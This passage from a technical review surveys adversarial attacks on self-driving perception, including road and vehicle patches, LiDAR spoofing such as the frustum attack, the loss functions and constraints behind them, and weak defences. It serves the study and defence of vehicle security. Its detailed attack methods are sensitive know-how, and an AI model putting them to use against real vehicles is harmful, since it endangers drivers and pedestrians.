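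Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack on six other fusion systems, all of which had detected every target before the attack. They also estimated each sensor's contribution to each system, as shares that add up to 100%. To do this, they changed only the panels' location (for LiDAR), colours (for the camera) or tilt (for radar) and measured how much the final confidence changed. The table includes Weighted Box Fusion, a standard method for merging finished boxes, for comparison.

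| System | How it combines sensors | Targets still detected | LiDAR share | Camera share | Radar share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Box Fusion | decision-level | not reported | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| BEVFusion | feature-level | 8% | 81% | 19% | no radar |
| CRFNet | feature-level | 4% | no LiDAR | 77% | 23% |
| RadarNet | feature-level | 2% | 90% | no camera | 10% |
| LFusion | feature-level | 0% | no LiDAR | 31% | 69% |
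| RRPN | radar picks the regions to search | 0% | no LiDAR | 1% | 99% |
| HD-FPNet | one sensor picks the regions to search | 10% | 19% | 72% | 9% |

HD-FPNet uses all three sensors, but its advantage over the two-sensor BEVFusion was only 2 percentage points, possibly because it relies little on radar. A fusion network learns how much to use each sensor, and a sensor it barely uses can't compensate when the others fail. Decision-level fusion, which merges finished boxes, spread the reliance far more evenly, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it is the more robust design when an attacker can reach only some of the sensors.

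However, the shares are rough estimates. Zhu and colleagues' measurements show that a panel's location also strongly affects the camera and radar, so the figures for LiDAR may be too high. Relying mainly on LiDAR also doesn't guarantee that a model can withstand attacks on the camera, since AVOD did so and still failed when an attacker altered only the image.

As a defence, they retrained the decision-level system to be less sensitive to objects in the locations the attack tends to use. The attack's success rate on KITTI fell from 94% to 50%.

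### Why simulated results may not carry over to the road

Much of the evidence for both attacks comes from edited recordings or simulators. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues repeated the rooftop attack on LiDAR-only detectors and found that the choice of test data can completely change the result. They placed an unoptimised sphere on car roofs in KITTI and in a simulated dataset that imitates KITTI, then measured the relative drop in each detector's bird's-eye-view score.

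| Detector | Plain sphere, KITTI | Plain sphere, simulated data | Best of their optimised objects, simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% | 37.9% | 37.6% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2% | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| SECOND | 1.3% | 43.9% | 43.0% |

On the simulated data, an ordinary sphere appeared to be a powerful attack against these three detectors, and optimising its shape did not make it stronger. One probable reason is that the detectors were trained on real KITTI recordings, so the simulated point clouds differed from their training data even before anyone added a sphere. The simulated dataset also has no labelled boxes, so Cheng, Zhang and colleagues treated the boxes each detector predicted on the clean data as correct.

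Noise had a similarly large effect. In a simulated scene where a vehicle cuts in ahead, an optimised object lowered PointPillars' mAP from 0.61 to 0.33. With random noise added to the simulation, mAP fell from 0.73 to 0.19, nearly twice as far. Oddly, the noise had raised mAP when there was no attack. The measured damage also depends on the scoring method. On KITTI recordings, one object reduced PointPillars' score by 24% for boxes seen from above and by 44% for full 3D boxes.

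These findings cast less doubt on the Apollo collisions than on rooftop results, because Apollo recognised the normal cone in the same simulator and stopped for it every time. They show why that comparison is necessary and suggest that a different simulator would change the exact success rates.

Materials are another source of error. LiDAR records how strongly a surface reflects each pulse, and the values differ between sensors. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues set these values to zero to isolate the effect of shape. Apollo's LiDAR detector uses reflection strength, so a printed object might behave differently from its digital model, and its behaviour might also vary with the material. They printed an object but report no success rate for it, so it doesn't show whether this happens. They left physical tests out of their formal protocol because of the cost and the lack of a standard set-up.

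Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed in 2026, only 15 included real-world testing, and fewer still covered a range of weather and lighting. Only 7 attacked systems that combine sensors. Khan and colleagues attribute the lack of real-world testing partly to cost, since outdoor tests need a closed track, safety drivers and an expensive instrumented car. Simulators are a poor substitute because their developers built them to test ordinary driving, and most can't reproduce an attack on several sensors with realistic physics. Khan and colleagues demonstrated their own new attack on edited KITTI data.

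The shortage also affects claims that fusion is a defence. Many of the 48 studies recommend fusion against the attack they describe without testing whether it works. In the poster *Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about fusion as a defence against false LiDAR signals. They propose a test framework built on Autoware, but it also runs in a simulator.

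### Commercial driverless cars

Neither attack was tested on a commercial driverless car. Cao and colleagues attacked public releases of Apollo and the detectors in Autoware. Baidu already ran a robotaxi service under the Apollo name at the time, but a result for the open-source release doesn't establish what the taxis would have done. Zhu and colleagues built their own test car using published detectors. Khan and colleagues also describe no test on a robotaxi, and note that academics rarely have access to the fusion software in commercial vehicles. They list an attack on Autopilot, but Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, and the attack targeted lane detection rather than obstacle detection.

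Both attacks also relied on full knowledge of the detectors, which is realistic to have for open-source software but much harder to get for a robotaxi. A commercial car may also have several cameras and LiDARs in different positions. Cao and colleagues expect this to make an adversarial shape harder to find, because the shape would have to work from several viewpoints at once, but they didn't test it.

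## Image patches against six fusion models

A 3D-printed obstacle or a foil panel changes the data of every sensor that records it, whereas a flat printed patch mainly changes the camera image, because its LiDAR points lie almost exactly where the bare surface's would. In a 2024 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Cheng and colleagues used such patches to attack fusion models without altering any LiDAR points. They assumed that the attacker knows the model's parameters and has recorded the target vehicle or stretch of road beforehand.

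AVOD relied mainly on LiDAR but still failed when an attacker altered the camera image. BEVFusion-PKU, the Peking University model, also relies mainly on LiDAR. Its mAP on nuScenes is 0.227 with cameras alone, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.679 with both. When Cheng and colleagues randomised a share of the pixels or a share of the LiDAR points, the fusion models lost considerably more accuracy from the change to the points.

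Cheng and colleagues tested six fusion models. Five combine the sensors at the feature level. TransFusion and DeepInteraction use cross-attention, UVTR puts both sensors' features on a shared 3D grid, and the two BEVFusion models use a shared bird's-eye-view grid. The sixth, PointAugmenting, works at the data level, attaching image features to LiDAR points before detection. The team also tested the camera-only BEVFormer for comparison, but did not test decision-level fusion.

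### Mapping the vulnerable parts of an image

In a first trial, a patch on the road made BEVFusion-PKU miss nearby objects but had no effect on DeepInteraction. An attacker therefore needs to know where in the image a patch will work against a given model. Optimising a separate patch for every position would take too long. The usual heatmaps for explaining a detector's decisions don't help, because they highlight what the detector normally uses, mostly the objects themselves.

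Cheng and colleagues instead solve one optimisation problem over the whole image. It has two unknowns: a perturbation p, which is a complete replacement image, and a mask M, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where x is the original. A pixel with M = 0 stays as it was, and a pixel with M = 1 takes its colour entirely from p. The optimiser adjusts p and M together to minimise

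L_adv + λ · L_mask

L_adv is the mean of the squared detection scores, so it falls as the model stops detecting objects. L_mask is the mean of the squared mask values, so it falls as the attack changes less of the image. The number λ sets the balance between them.

At the minimum, the two losses pull equally hard on each pixel i:

2λ · Mᵢ / N = − ∂L_adv / ∂Mᵢ

N is the number of pixels. The right-hand side is how much the attack would gain from replacing a little more of pixel i. If that gain is four times as large for a pixel on a pedestrian as for a pixel in the sky, the mask value is four times as large too. The finished mask therefore shows how sensitive each part of the image is to attack.

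Cheng and colleagues classify each model by computing the map for ten scenes and averaging it separately over the boxes of detected objects and over the background. A model is object-sensitive if its object average is more than three times its background average, and globally sensitive otherwise. The two BEVFusion models were globally sensitive, and the other five were object-sensitive. For DeepInteraction and BEVFusion-PKU, the pattern stayed the same with coarser maps.

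The threshold of 3 is a judgment call, and the paper shows the maps and labels but not the ratios, so it's hard to tell whether any model came close to it. The label is also relative, so a model that is slightly sensitive everywhere and one that is extremely sensitive everywhere would both count as globally sensitive. Measuring how much damage a patch does requires an actual attack.

### A patch on the road and a patch on the target

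The label determines which of two attacks is appropriate. Both minimise the squared detection scores, averaged over many frames and over random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. They differ in where the patch is placed and which scores they include.

A background patch lies on the road and lowers the scores of all objects in the scene. It should work only on globally sensitive models. Cheng and colleagues simulated a 2 by 2.5 metre patch on the ground 7 metres ahead of a car waiting at a traffic light in a nuScenes recording. They optimised the patch on the first 245 frames and tested it on the remaining 245, in which some objects had moved and others were new.

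A target patch sits on one vehicle and lowers only that vehicle's score. The team used another recording, with a vehicle close ahead, and covered about a ninth of that vehicle's rear with a patch one metre square. They again optimised the patch on the first half of the frames and tested it on the second.

Fixing the position first has a practical advantage. An earlier method that optimises a patch's position and content together also fooled DeepInteraction and BEVFusion-PKU on single images. But over a whole scene, it can place the patch partly on a moving object and partly on the background, which nobody could do with a printed patch.

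The table shows the mAP for all objects with and without the background patch, and the target's average score with and without the target patch.

| Model | Fusion | Sensitivity | mAP, background patch | Target's score, target patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | feature-level | object | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | feature-level | object | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
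| UVTR | feature-level | object | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | data-level | object | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | feature-level | global | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | feature-level | global | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFormer | camera only | object | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The background patch's effects matched the labels. It cut mAP by 57% for BEVFusion-PKU and by 38% for BEVFusion-MIT, the model of Liu and colleagues, and changed it by no more than 1.4% for any other model. Detection of pedestrians and trailers worsened most. BEVFusion-PKU's average precision for pedestrians dropped from 0.990 to 0.242.

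The size of these drops depends heavily on the scene. BEVFusion-PKU's clean score here, 0.824, is far above its 0.679 on the whole dataset. The mean covers seven classes, and several of them have a clean average precision of 0.99 or higher, which suggests that the scene contains only a few easy examples of each, so hiding one trailer may lower the mean as much as hiding a whole row of cars. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all seven processed the same frames.

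The target patch worked on all six models, whether they used data-level or feature-level fusion. Averaged over the models, the target's score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while the mAP for the other objects in the scene barely changed. Every model's average ended up below 0.3, the threshold that Cheng and colleagues use for a valid detection, though the target may still have scored above it in some frames.

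### Why a road patch disturbs BEVFusion but not DeepInteraction

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the network that extracts features from the camera image. DeepInteraction, UVTR, TransFusion and BEVFormer use a ResNet, in which each layer computes a feature from a small neighbourhood, usually 3 by 3 positions. A patch therefore mostly affects nearby features, although stacking many layers widens the neighbourhood. The two BEVFusion models use Swin Transformer, whose self-attention lets a feature draw on more distant parts of the image, so a pattern on the road can alter the features of a pedestrian whose pixels are unchanged.

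The way the models combine the two sensors could have the same effect. If the patch makes BEVFusion overestimate the distance to that piece of road, the patch's features end up in the grid cells behind it, where the pedestrians are standing. BEVFusion picks its candidate objects from the fused grid, so a pedestrian in an altered cell may never become a candidate. DeepInteraction builds its initial candidates from LiDAR features, and a patch on the road doesn't change the laser points a pedestrian returns.

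*Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) found that BEVFusion tended to be more vulnerable than TransFusion when both the images and the point clouds contained adversarial changes. The paper attributes this to BEVFusion generating candidates from combined features, whereas TransFusion at first uses only the point cloud.

The results for the seven models can't show whether the image network or the fusion design explains global sensitivity. Cheng and colleagues leave PointAugmenting out of their comparison of image networks, but elsewhere they describe its image network as convolutional, like ResNet. The two BEVFusion models are therefore the only ones that use a Swin Transformer, and they are also the only ones that are globally sensitive. If sensitivity had nothing to do with the image network, the chance of such a match would be 1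 in 21. But these two models are also the only ones that combine camera and LiDAR features on a bird's-eye-view grid, so the same calculation supports the fusion design equally well. The two models are also so similar that they hardly count as separate cases.

When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet50 and kept its fusion design, the sensitivity map became more concentrated on objects, which suggests that the image network affects where the model is sensitive. BEVFormer is consistent with this, because it also builds a bird's-eye-view grid from images but uses a ResNet and is object-sensitive. However, the team only compared the maps and did not test the retrained model directly by attacking it with a road patch. Testing a TransFusion model with Swin Transformer would show whether LiDAR-based candidates protect a model whose image features mix over long distances.

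### Resisting the road patch and still depending on the image

Cheng and colleagues call globally sensitive models more vulnerable because both attacks work on them. But such a model doesn't necessarily rely more on the image to detect a particular object. The target patch reduced the target's score by 69% in BEVFusion-MIT, the smallest drop among the six fusion models, and by 83% in DeepInteraction.

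Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in the same direction in *AdvMTO*. They inserted a simulated traffic cone into nuScenes recordings and optimised its colours to hide the cone itself. They counted an attack as successful if the cone's score fell from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. Colour changes alone succeeded in 100% of placements against DeepInteraction but only 23% against BEVFusion-MIT.

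They also optimised the cone's shape and colours together, then replaced the clean cone with the altered one in one sensor's data at a time. The table gives the cone's average score.

| Where the altered cone appears | BEVFusion-MIT | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Image only | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| LiDAR only | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

DeepInteraction's score for the cone depends mostly on the image, and BEVFusion-MIT's mostly on the LiDAR. Zhu and colleagues' panel experiments also found that BEVFusion relied mainly on LiDAR. The DeepInteraction result is surprising because adding a camera barely raises the model's overall mAP on nuScenes, though an average over all classes is a poor guide to any one class. A cone returns few laser points and has an easily recognisable colour pattern, so the image probably matters more for cones than for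 cars.

The two models therefore rank in opposite orders under the road patch and the altered cone. An engineer who chose DeepInteraction for its resistance to road patches would get a model that fails more easily when the attacker can change the object's own surface. Cui and colleagues altered the cone only in recordings, so their percentages don't show how well a painted cone would work on a street.

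### Fusion compared with one sensor

Adding LiDAR to the camera helped a little against the target patch. The patch lowered the target's score by 90% for BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, and by 69% to 89% for the fusion models. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* also found that adversarial changes harm fusion models less than camera-only ones. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the benefit made little practical difference because every model's average score was below the detection threshold.

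In Cui and colleagues' cone attack, at least one fusion model, BEVFusion-MIT, had a clearer advantage over the camera-only detector, BEVFormer. BEVFormer missed the cone in 85% of placements, even though the optimiser could change each colour value by only a fifth as much as it could for the fusion models. Because the limits differed, BEVFormer can't be ranked against DeepInteraction.

With the patch on the road, a fusion model can do worse than a camera-only detector even when its LiDAR data is intact. BEVFormer, which uses no LiDAR, lost 1% of its mAP and scored 0.514. BEVFusion-PKU, which had been far better on clean data, fell to 0.353, while BEVFusion-MIT stayed slightly ahead of BEVFormer at 0.553. The models differ in many ways besides the LiDAR, so a fairer test would attack the camera-only versions of the two BEVFusion models, which Cheng and colleagues didn't do.

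A LiDAR-only detector is again the harder baseline to beat, since a flat patch hardly affects it. Across nuScenes, the LiDAR-only version of BEVFusion-PKU reaches 96% of the fusion model's mAP. The road patch cut the fusion model's mAP by 57%. Unless the LiDAR-only version is unusually bad at this one intersection, it would have detected much more than the fusion model did under attack.

### Newer attacks from the road and the roadside

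Later work on road patches has mostly moved to detectors without LiDAR. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) designed posters that look like ordinary road surface but make a detector report a vehicle where there is none. They tested the posters on three camera-only detectors and no fusion models. Their test platform carried a LiDAR, but they used it only to label objects for training.

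The study used two versions of each detector, one with ResNet50 and one with Swin Transformer, so it partly tests Cheng and colleagues' explanation. An attempt counted as a success if the detector reported an object within two metres of the poster's centre.

| Detector | With ResNet50 | With Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| BEVDet4D | 49.1% | 39.1% |
| BEVFormer | 44.5% | 37.3% |

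Swin Transformer was slightly more robust in all three cases. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because these phantoms appear at the poster itself, so the attack doesn't need to influence distant parts of the image. But their advice to prefer ResNet50 helps at best against patches that hide objects elsewhere in the scene.

The BEVFormer results also show that the label "object-sensitive" applies only to attacks that hide objects. A road patch optimised to hide objects did almost nothing to BEVFormer, while a road poster optimised to create a phantom succeeded in more than a third of attempts. Cheng and colleagues' map measures only sensitivity to hiding, since its loss contains only the scores of detected objects. It is not yet known whether such posters would create phantoms in a fusion model. TransFusion should resist them, because it takes its candidates from LiDAR features,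 which a flat poster can't supply. BEVFusion could be more exposed, because its image features reach grid cells that contain no LiDAR points.

*SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used solid objects instead of flat patches. It placed an object next to a vehicle, without touching it, and optimised the object to disrupt detection of vehicles around it. It too targeted camera-only detectors.

### From recorded frames to a printed patch

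Cheng and colleagues repeated the road-patch attack on BEVFusion-PKU in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with virtual sensors matching those of nuScenes. They optimised the patch with one set of pedestrians and tested it with another. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.457 to 0.184 at noon, and by between 53% and 66% at three other times of day.

For the physical test, the team printed the patch and laid it on a closed road. Using a phone on a tripod at the height of the nuScenes front camera, they photographed three people standing in the positions of three pedestrians from a nuScenes recording. They then replaced the front images in 30 frames of that recording with their photographs and kept the recorded LiDAR data and the other five camera views.

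| | Average score of the three pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Original nuScenes images | 0.673 |
| New photographs, no patch | 0.672 |
| New photographs with the patch | 0.217 |

The first two rows have similar results, so combining new photographs with old laser points did not alone confuse the model. The fall to 0.217 is good evidence that the pattern still works when printed and photographed in daylight. The test doesn't show how much of the effect came from optimising the pattern, because the team compared the patch with bare road and not with an ordinary printed sheet of the same size.

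It also didn't involve a moving car or a LiDAR. Cheng and colleagues say they didn't attack a real self-driving car because of cost and safety. They also didn't run a complete driving system in simulation, because the open-source ones, Apollo and Autoware, merge finished detection boxes and don't contain models like BEVFusion.

The road patch works only at close range. A larger patch of 3 by 5 metres reduced mAP by 59% to 71% at distances from 7 to 9 metres, but by only 9% at 9.5 metres and 0.3% at 10 metres. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the patch covers fewer pixels as it gets farther away. That can't be the whole explanation, because a flat patch on the road loses only about 15% of its pixels between 9 and 9.5 metres. A car approaching at normal speed would detect the pedestrians well before the patch could hide them. The attack is better suited to a car waiting at a junction or creeping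 through a car park, which is the situation Cheng and colleagues have in mind. Such a car could move off while someone is crossing.

A larger target patch can work from farther away. In the simulator, a one-metre square used against DeepInteraction still cut the target's score by 78% at 15 metres. A half-metre square was nearly as effective at 5 metres (79%) but lowered the score by only 4% at 15 metres. A car following closely in slow traffic could therefore miss a patched vehicle. At higher speeds, the patch would have to work from much farther away than Cheng and colleagues tested.

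### Filtering the image

In the first version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues tried five ways of cleaning the image before it reaches the model: JPEG compression, reducing the number of distinct colour values, median blurring, adding random noise, and an autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input). None requires retraining. They tested each at several strengths on DeepInteraction with the target patch.

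Stronger filtering lowered the attack's success rate, but it also made the model miss the target when no patch was present. The attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time at every setting that left normal detection largely intact. Cheng and colleagues think these filters mainly remove faint changes that people can't see. A printed patch isn't limited to faint colour changes, and its large, high-contrast shapes survive the filtering. JPEG compression failed against the rooftop object for a similar reason.

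The only other defence the paper discusses is switching BEVFusion-MIT to ResNet50. At best, this would limit the damage to the object carrying the patch, since all four ResNet models in the experiment still failed on that object. The paper also doesn't report how accurate BEVFusion-MIT remained after the switch.

### Cameras with radar

The camera was no safer as an input when paired with radar instead of LiDAR. Zhou tested five camera-radar models on nuScenes in 2026, two that detect objects (RADIANT and CRN) and three that estimate distance for each pixel. The attacks on the camera were three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an extra lens. The attacks on radar gave its points wrong distances, removed some of them, or added false ones. Each test altered only one sensor's data.

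The table gives the relative drop in mAP for the two object detectors, at the strongest setting of each attack.

| Attack | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 25% | 25% |
| Vertical motion blur | 25% | 25% |
| Extra lens | 26% | 23% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 4% | 8% |
| 70% of radar points missing | 3% | 3% |
| 50% more radar points, all false | 2% | 7% |

The 25% loss is smaller than the 57% that BEVFusion-PKU suffered, but it probably means that the models failed almost completely in the attacked view. Zhou altered only the front camera, one of six. With six of the seven kinds of blur, both models' scores levelled off at about 75% of their clean values as the blur got stronger, probably because the models detected almost nothing in the blurred view and the remaining score came from the other five. Radar points from the area in front were intact throughout, so radar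 seems to have compensated for very little.

Camera blur also harmed distance estimation more than radar attacks did. In one model, Cam&mmWave, strong vertical motion blur made the average distance error five times as large, while the worst radar attack increased it by 13%.

Zhou's explanation is that these models first look for objects in the image and then keep only the radar points that match them. This filter discards many false radar points, but an object the model misses in the image is unlikely to be recovered through radar. TransFusion and DeepInteraction start from LiDAR features instead, yet a patch on the target hid it from them too. The camera is thus a weak point even in models that mostly don't depend on it. Blur removes information that a camera-radar model needs, while a patch adds misleading information that can harm even a model that hardly needs the image.

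None of Zhou's attacks were optimised against a model, so the small effect of the radar attacks does not guarantee that an attacker who chooses where the false points go would also have little effect.

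## False and missing LiDAR points with untouched images

An attacker who aims a laser at a LiDAR can make it record false points in chosen places, because the LiDAR registers the incoming pulses as reflections of its own. A different pattern of pulses can make it lose the points of a real object. Researchers call both kinds of attack spoofing.

LiDAR spoofing falsifies the point cloud but leaves the camera image correct, which is the reverse of an attack with a printed patch. If a second sensor provides redundancy, a fusion model should be able to use the correct image to make up for the false point cloud.

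### Hiding a car with points above its roof

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) added false LiDAR points above a car's roof to hide the car from MVX-Net, which appends image features to each LiDAR point. They left the image and the car's own LiDAR points unchanged. The attacker in their scenario knows the model's parameters and hides beside the road.

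A spoofed point can't go just anywhere in space. Yang and colleagues impose three constraints:

- Each laser ray records at most one point, because LiDARs on self-driving cars often keep only the strongest return. Two false points can't lie one behind the other on the same ray.
- The vertical angle of a point has to match one of the scanner's beams.
- All the false points have to lie within a narrow horizontal sector, because attackers can generally reach only about 10 degrees at once.

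To satisfy these constraints, they describe each false point by two angles and its distance from the LiDAR. The algorithm draws the angles at random and optimises only the distance, so each point can move only along its ray. If the optimiser could also change the angles, it would move points into the gaps between beams, where a LiDAR never measures, and the attack would work only on a data file. The random draw may put the points on unhelpful rays, so when an attempt fails, the algorithm starts again with new angles.

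The optimiser minimises

L = Σ IoU(b, b\*) · log(score(b))

over all candidate boxes b that have an IoU above 0.1 with the car's true box b\* and a score above 0.1. This resembles the loss for the rooftop object but has the opposite emphasis. Lowering a candidate's score by 0.01 reduces the loss by about 0.05 times its IoU if the score is 0.2, but by only 0.011 times its IoU if the score is 0.9. The attack therefore gains more from finishing off weak candidates than from reducing confident ones.

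The false points had to stay inside a region 3.6 metres long, 3.6 metres wide and 1 metre tall above the car. At 20 metres, the region's height covers 2.9 degrees. The upper beams of the KITTI scanner are a third of a degree apart, so eight or nine of them cross the region. Its width covers 10.3 degrees, almost exactly the sector that the attacker can reach. A scanner with 64 beams and 120,000 points per turn measures about every 0.19 degrees, or 54 times across that width. By this rough estimate, about 460 rays cross the region, so an attack with 20 points uses 4% of them and one with 200 points uses 43%. At 40 metres only about 115 rays cross it, so 200 points would no longer fit.

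Yang and colleagues tried to hide 100 randomly chosen KITTI cars. They hid 39% of them with 20 false points and 99% with 200. Adding points beyond about 100 made less difference.

These rates are much higher than the 8% of KITTI cars that the rooftop object hid from MMF when Tu, Li and colleagues optimised it through the LiDAR branch. But that object was a single solid shape that had to work on every car, while Yang and colleagues optimised a separate cloud of loose points for each car, in a region with five times the floor area. The comparison therefore doesn't show that MVX-Net is weaker than MMF.

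MVX-Net missed the car despite the untouched photograph, probably because image features enter the network only through LiDAR points. The car's real points still carry features from the car's pixels, but each false point carries features from whatever the photograph shows at its position, such as a tree or the sky. MVX-Net computes its boxes from neighbourhoods of points, so the false points change the result even though every image feature is genuine.

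Cars farther from the LiDAR were easier to hide. Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,016 cars between 5 and 45 metres away that MVX-Net had detected with high confidence. They point out that a nearby car returns more points, which gives the model more evidence of the car to offset the false points. The attack's loss function may also contribute, since it does little to lower the scores of confident boxes.

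In another test, with 950 cars, the attack worked best on cars directly ahead. Distance could explain this too, because many of the cars at the edge of the view in KITTI's street scenes are parked close by, while a car straight ahead can be far away.

Yang and colleagues didn't run the attack on a LiDAR-only detector for comparison, such as MVX-Net's own LiDAR-only version, so their result shows that a correct image doesn't guarantee protection, but not whether it helps at all. They also tested the attack only in simulation. Their algorithm adds false points to the recorded sweep without removing the real returns on the same rays, so a ray that hit a building behind the car can end up with two points. They don't report how precisely an attacker would have to place each point.

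### Phantoms on an empty road

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) directly compared how phantom objects affect fusion and LiDAR-only detectors. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model and can add up to 200 points. They began with a simple attack from earlier work, which copies the LiDAR points of a partly hidden car and places them 5 to 8 metres ahead, whatever the camera shows there.

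This attack often fooled the three LiDAR-only detectors (PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR) when it used 60 or more points. Three of the four fusion models (AVOD, Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet) usually reported a phantom object in fewer than 5% of attempts. The two Frustum models, which fuse at the data level, look for 3D objects only in the cone of space behind each box from an image detector. Because the camera image shows an empty road, there is no box and therefore no cone to search.

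The exception was EPNET, a feature-level model that combines image features with LiDAR point features. Hallyburton and colleagues suspect that EPNET reports objects too readily. Nearly 40% of its detections on clean KITTI data are false, and it makes more than twice as many false detections as AVOD.

AVOD may have resisted the phantoms because it needs support from the image when the LiDAR evidence is weak. A phantom of 200 points is weak evidence, since a fully visible car 5 to 8 metres away returns well over a thousand. AVOD had found 91% of the objects in the LiDAR data even when Park and colleagues paired the sweeps with photographs of other streets, but those sweeps contained complete cars.

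### Phantoms in line with a real car

Hallyburton and colleagues then designed an attack that gets this support from the unaltered photograph. A camera doesn't record distance, so a car in the image is consistent with LiDAR points anywhere along the same line of sight. A car 1.8 metres wide and 25 metres away covers the same pixel columns as an object 2.3 metres wide and 32 metres away.

The attacker therefore places the false points in front of or behind a real car, inside the frustum, the cut-off pyramid that extends from the camera through the car's outline. Hallyburton and colleagues named this method the frustum attack. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is but doesn't need access to the camera or the model. Checks that compare the two sensors in the image plane tend to miss the attack because the false points line up with the real car in the image.

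In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 LiDAR points. The researchers added 20 false points randomly around a spot 7 metres behind it. Frustum PointNet then detected a car at the false points but missed the real one.

The attack worked on all five fusion systems they tested, which cover all three levels of fusion.

| Fusion system | Level | Why the image appears to support the false points |
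|---|---|---|
| Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet | data | the false points lie in the cone behind a genuine image box |
| AVOD | feature (proposals) | the image crop for the false position shows the real car |
| EPNET | feature (points) | the false points project onto the real car's pixels |
| Apollo | decision | the camera detector reports a genuine car in the same direction |

For every system except Apollo, and for the three LiDAR-only detectors, the researchers simulated the attack on the cars in KITTI's validation set. They varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and their position from 10 metres in front of the real car to 30 metres behind it. They made more than 75 million attempts, about 11 million per detector.

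A car counts as attackable if at least one combination of the number and position of false points creates a phantom near them. Between 15 and 60 metres, nearly 100% of cars were attackable for every detector, except for a dip between 40 and 60 metres with Frustum ConvNet. The attack could also make a detector miss the real car. At 35 metres, well-placed false points hid about half of the cars from each detector except EPNET.

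However, these figures describe an attacker who can pick the best of hundreds of combinations for each car, since each detector was tested with 11 million attempts. If each combination had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 500 combinations would succeed 99% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since neighbouring positions tend to succeed or fail together. But an attacker who doesn't know the model can't tell in advance which combination will work, so the success rate of a single attempt is lower than the share of attackable cars.

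Other results suggest that the attack works at many positions. It succeeded widely against AVOD at long range, and its success rate levelled off as more points were added. A random cluster worked nearly as well as points in the outline of a car, which makes the attack less sensitive to errors in placement. It failed mainly when the false points were so close to the real car that the detector merged the two. Hallyburton and colleagues leave open why detectors are so easily fooled in the space behind a car, which the car normally hides from the LiDAR.

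Fusion provided no clear advantage in these tests. Nearly every car was attackable with every detector, so the share of attackable cars can't be used to rank the detectors. The average minimum number of points needed to create a phantom is more informative, though it was below 20 for nearly all of them. At medium range, fooling Frustum PointNet took considerably more points than fooling the others. AVOD and Frustum ConvNet took about as many as PIXOR, which uses no camera, and EPNET took as few as PointPillars and PointRCNN, which also use no camera. How a detector processes the LiDAR points seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses a camera.

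False points have worse consequences in fusion models like Frustum PointNet, which reports exactly one 3D object for each image box. If it bases that object on the false points, it reports a phantom car and misses the real one. A detector without this rule could report both cars, which might cause unnecessary braking, but it would still detect the real car.

The frustum attack needs a real object in the same direction as the phantom. An attacker who could also project a matching image for the camera, as *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes, could place the phantom where there is no real object.

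### From single frames to braking

Driving software tracks objects over time and discards detections that don't fit an object's predicted path. Hallyburton and colleagues tested whether a series of false detections could pass such a check by feeding Frustum PointNet's output into a standard tracker, which accepted only detections close enough to the predicted position.

At a simulated crossing, the attacker moved a cluster of false points behind a car 35 metres away so that the car seemed to accelerate towards the victim. Over two seconds, the detector and tracker accepted eight of the ten false positions. The predicted path then led to a collision in just over a second, although the real car was standing still.

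In a motorway scenario, both cars travelled at the same speed and the tracker already had an accurate track of the car ahead. Five false positions in one second, each slightly farther away, were enough to make that car appear to speed up and pull away. A car with adaptive cruise control would then accelerate towards a vehicle that hadn't moved away.

There is less evidence about Apollo, the only decision-level system, than about the others. Hallyburton and colleagues recorded one simulated drive behind another car, added the false points to the recording, ran Apollo on the altered recording, and replayed Apollo's commands in the simulator. Apollo reported a new object nearby and braked hard in the middle of its lane. This shows that the attack can work on decision-level fusion, but not how often it does.

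They also carried out the spoofing with real equipment, producing a cluster of points behind a real car and moving the cluster steadily closer or farther away. The LiDAR and the laser both stood still, but an unnecessary emergency stop matters only if the attacked car is moving, and keeping a laser aimed at a moving car's LiDAR is much harder.

### A newer fusion detector against phantoms and missing points

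Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, compared newer detectors on a shared set of simulated spoofing attacks in which the attacker doesn't know the model. They altered the Waymo Open validation recordings in twelve ways, producing more than 460,000 point clouds. Half of the versions add a phantom vehicle, and the other half remove points around a real one. Each attack lasts up to 32 frames, or 3.2 seconds, followed by an equally long pause.

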